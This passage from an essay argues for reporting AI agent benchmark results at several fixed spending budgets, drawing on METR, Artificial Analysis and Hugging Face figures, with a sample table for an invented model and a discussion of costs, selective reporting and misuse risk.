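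METR then ran agents on the problem, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model.

Suppose an agent speeds up training by 1.1% for $1,000 and by 1.2% for $3,000. At METR's rate, a human would need $2,750 for the smaller gain and $3,000 for the larger one. The agent's expenditure horizon is therefore $3,000. But a sensible customer would stop the agent at $1,000, saving $1,750 compared with a human, and hire a human for the rest.

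METR prefers to make this comparison in money rather than time because an AI company choosing between people and agents has to pay for either, along with the experiments they run. In most of the NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so a chart of the agents' tokens alone would have left out most of it.

The human rate is very uncertain because it is based on two interviews and a language model's estimates of how much work past contributions took. The companies may also have trained their models on this contest. And the comparison covers only agents working alone, though many customers will want a person and an agent to work together.

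### What evaluators and companies publish now

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, plots each system's score against its cost per task, so readers can see how much of a gain in score came with higher spending. Early comparisons of o1 and o3 lacked this information.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced new per-task metrics in June, when it shifted its index towards agent work. It now charts the index against cost, time and output tokens per task. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any model, and averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Comparable models had a median score of 40 and a median time of about 13 minutes per task. The $3.76 for Fable 5.1 probably comes from an older version of the index with different tasks, so the two costs shouldn't be compared directly.

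Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.1 Terra six times, at effort settings from no reasoning to maximum, so readers can plot a rough capability curve. But companies sometimes change how much work a setting involves. The firm's "identical conditions" don't guarantee equal budgets either, because it lets each reasoning model write as many tokens per reply as its developer allows. It also runs four of the nine benchmarks, worth 45% of its index, only once per task, so those results can't show whether a model would succeed again on the same task.

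Developers' disclosures vary. In the introduction to its November announcement, Anthropic gives Fable 5.2's prices and reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but doesn't say how many agents or tokens this took. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model strong but very expensive at high effort, and less efficient at medium and low effort. A customer who saw only the top score could easily choose the wrong setting.

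As METR notes, OpenAI reported in May how its model's chance of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem, a famous question in geometry, changed with the amount of compute. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes report covers only one budget, and Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't give the amount of inference used for its cyberattack results, so readers can't draw a similar curve from either.

### What it would cost

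Testing agents is already expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Doing each run eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. Testing one agent once on GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants, can cost $2,829.

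The extra cost of reporting results at several budgets depends mostly on the largest budget. Stating the budget costs nothing, and the logs of long runs already contain the results at smaller budgets. If an evaluator prefers separate runs and the largest budget is $100 per run, adding runs at $10 and $1 raises the bill by at most 11%, or about $4,400 on a $40,000 evaluation. Raising the cap to $1,000 could add another $400,000.

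Evaluators can save money by testing systems on fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that some older question-and-answer benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best method keeps only tasks that past systems solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But this method could hide the benefit of larger budgets, because it may remove the hard tasks that models solve only when given more to spend.

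A laboratory, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same runs, then publish little more than an average score. If they released the full logs in a common format, as Hugging Face recommends, others could calculate how scores change with spending without running the models again. Low-budget logs can't show how a model would have performed on a larger budget, so someone still has to pay for the long runs.

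If only developers can afford to test models at high spending levels, outsiders will have to trust the developers' curves of performance against spending. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising compute costs are squeezing outside evaluators and that some get far less time with new models before release. Governments or developers could fund a few long runs by independent testers, who would need access early enough to finish them.

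A report needs to describe the scaffold as well as the price. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, and another with a different model and scaffold scored 42% for $171.

### Flattering settings, forecasts and misuse

Developers can make a model look better by choosing which spending levels to report. Suppose model A scores 40% at $1 and 50% at $100, while model B scores 30% and 60%. A's developer could publish only the $1 result and B's only the $100 result, and each could truthfully claim that its model scored higher at the budget it reported. If an independent body set fixed budgets, developers couldn't do this. They could still publish results from their favourite scaffold, as long as they also published results from a standard one.

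A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 shows why evaluators should also publish results at intermediate settings. Anthropic had written that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at maximum effort. Two days after publication, it changed this to high effort, a lower setting. Anyone who chose maximum effort on the assumption that it was always best would have paid more for a worse result.

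Forecasts for larger budgets are harder to defend than measured results, and AISI still lists whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones as an open question. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that safety tests should include such forecasts anyway. Attackers can adapt by trying many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve their attacks, so the original test may miss much of what they could do. A clearly labeled forecast is still better than silently treating the last measured score as the limit.

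Published curves might also help attackers decide how much to spend. If a model's success rate at breaking into networks climbs sharply between $1,000 and $10,000, a criminal who gave up at $1,000 may try again. Attackers can find this out without published curves, but only by paying for failed runs. Defenders need the same information to judge who can afford an attack. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of a curve helps in assessing misuse by people with few resources, and the high end misuse by well-funded groups.

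For the most dangerous abilities, an evaluator could give regulators the full curve of performance against spending and tell the public only the largest budget tested and whether performance was still rising. Details of the tasks and scaffold would probably help an attacker more than the curve would, so the case for keeping those secret is stronger. For ordinary coding or office work, the risk is too small to justify withholding results.

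Many readers will still want one number. Artificial Analysis defends its index as "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". A busy reader can't study nine curves for each of 70 models, so a headline score is useful. Evaluators can state its conditions in a few words, as in "65 at maximum effort, $26.54 per task", and link to the other results.

### A sample report

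The table below gives results for an invented model on 100 software repairs. The model attempts each repair five times at each budget, and the evaluator grades only its final answer.

| | $1 cap | $10 cap | $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate across all runs | 30% | 47% | 57% |
| Repairs completed in at least two of five runs | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| Repairs completed in all five runs | 14% | 28% | 38% |
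| Average cost per run | $0.75 | $4.70 | $34.20 |
| Scaffold | One agent with a command line | Same | Same |
| Feedback | Existing tests, no answer key | Same | Same |
| Gain from the last doubling of the cap | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Still rising? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but more slowly |

A citizen can see that someone who watched a few $1 runs would mostly have seen failures, while someone who watched $100 runs would mostly have seen successes. The row for all five runs also helps readers avoid being too optimistic, because it shows that the model reliably completes only 38% of the repairs even with a $100 cap.

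A buyer can work out whether a larger budget is worth it. Raising the cap from $1 to $10 adds $3.95 to the average run and 17 successes per 100 runs, so each extra success costs about $23. Raising it from $10 to $100 costs $295 per extra success. If an engineer would charge $200 for a repair, it is cheaper to stop the model at $10 and give the engineer the repairs that still fail the tests. A buyer whose software has no tests should expect worse results, because the model could check its work against tests here.

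A regulator should look first at the last two rows. At the $100 cap, the score was still rising by about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the regulator should ask for a longer test or a forecast before treating 57% as the model's limit. The regulator should also ask how a team of agents would do, since the table covers only one agent. Success at software repairs isn't enough to judge a model's danger, so the regulator would also need the same kind of table for tasks such as cyberattacks.

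Results at three fixed budgets would suit most public reports on agents. Evaluators could put the logs and the full curve of performance against budget in an appendix. A single score with its budget would be enough for tests where performance levels off at a low budget.

### Whether it would improve public understanding

There is no good evidence yet that reporting results at several spending levels helps the public understand AI. McFadyen and colleagues and AISI support their proposals with measurements of models, not with tests of what readers learn. METR's note mostly leaves aside whether a metric is easy to understand.

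A curve could confuse people, especially if it has the kind of logarithmic cost axis that Ord criticised. People who don't know which level of AI they are using would also struggle to find their chatbot on a curve plotted against tokens. Labels such as "a typical free chat" or "an agent working overnight" might help them more, if evaluators could keep the labels accurate as products change.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning each person to see a single score, a table of scores at three budgets, or a full curve for the same model. They could then ask whether a free chatbot would probably complete a particular repair, and whether 57% is the most anyone could get from the model. A good format would help people answer both questions correctly without making them overconfident about untested budgets.
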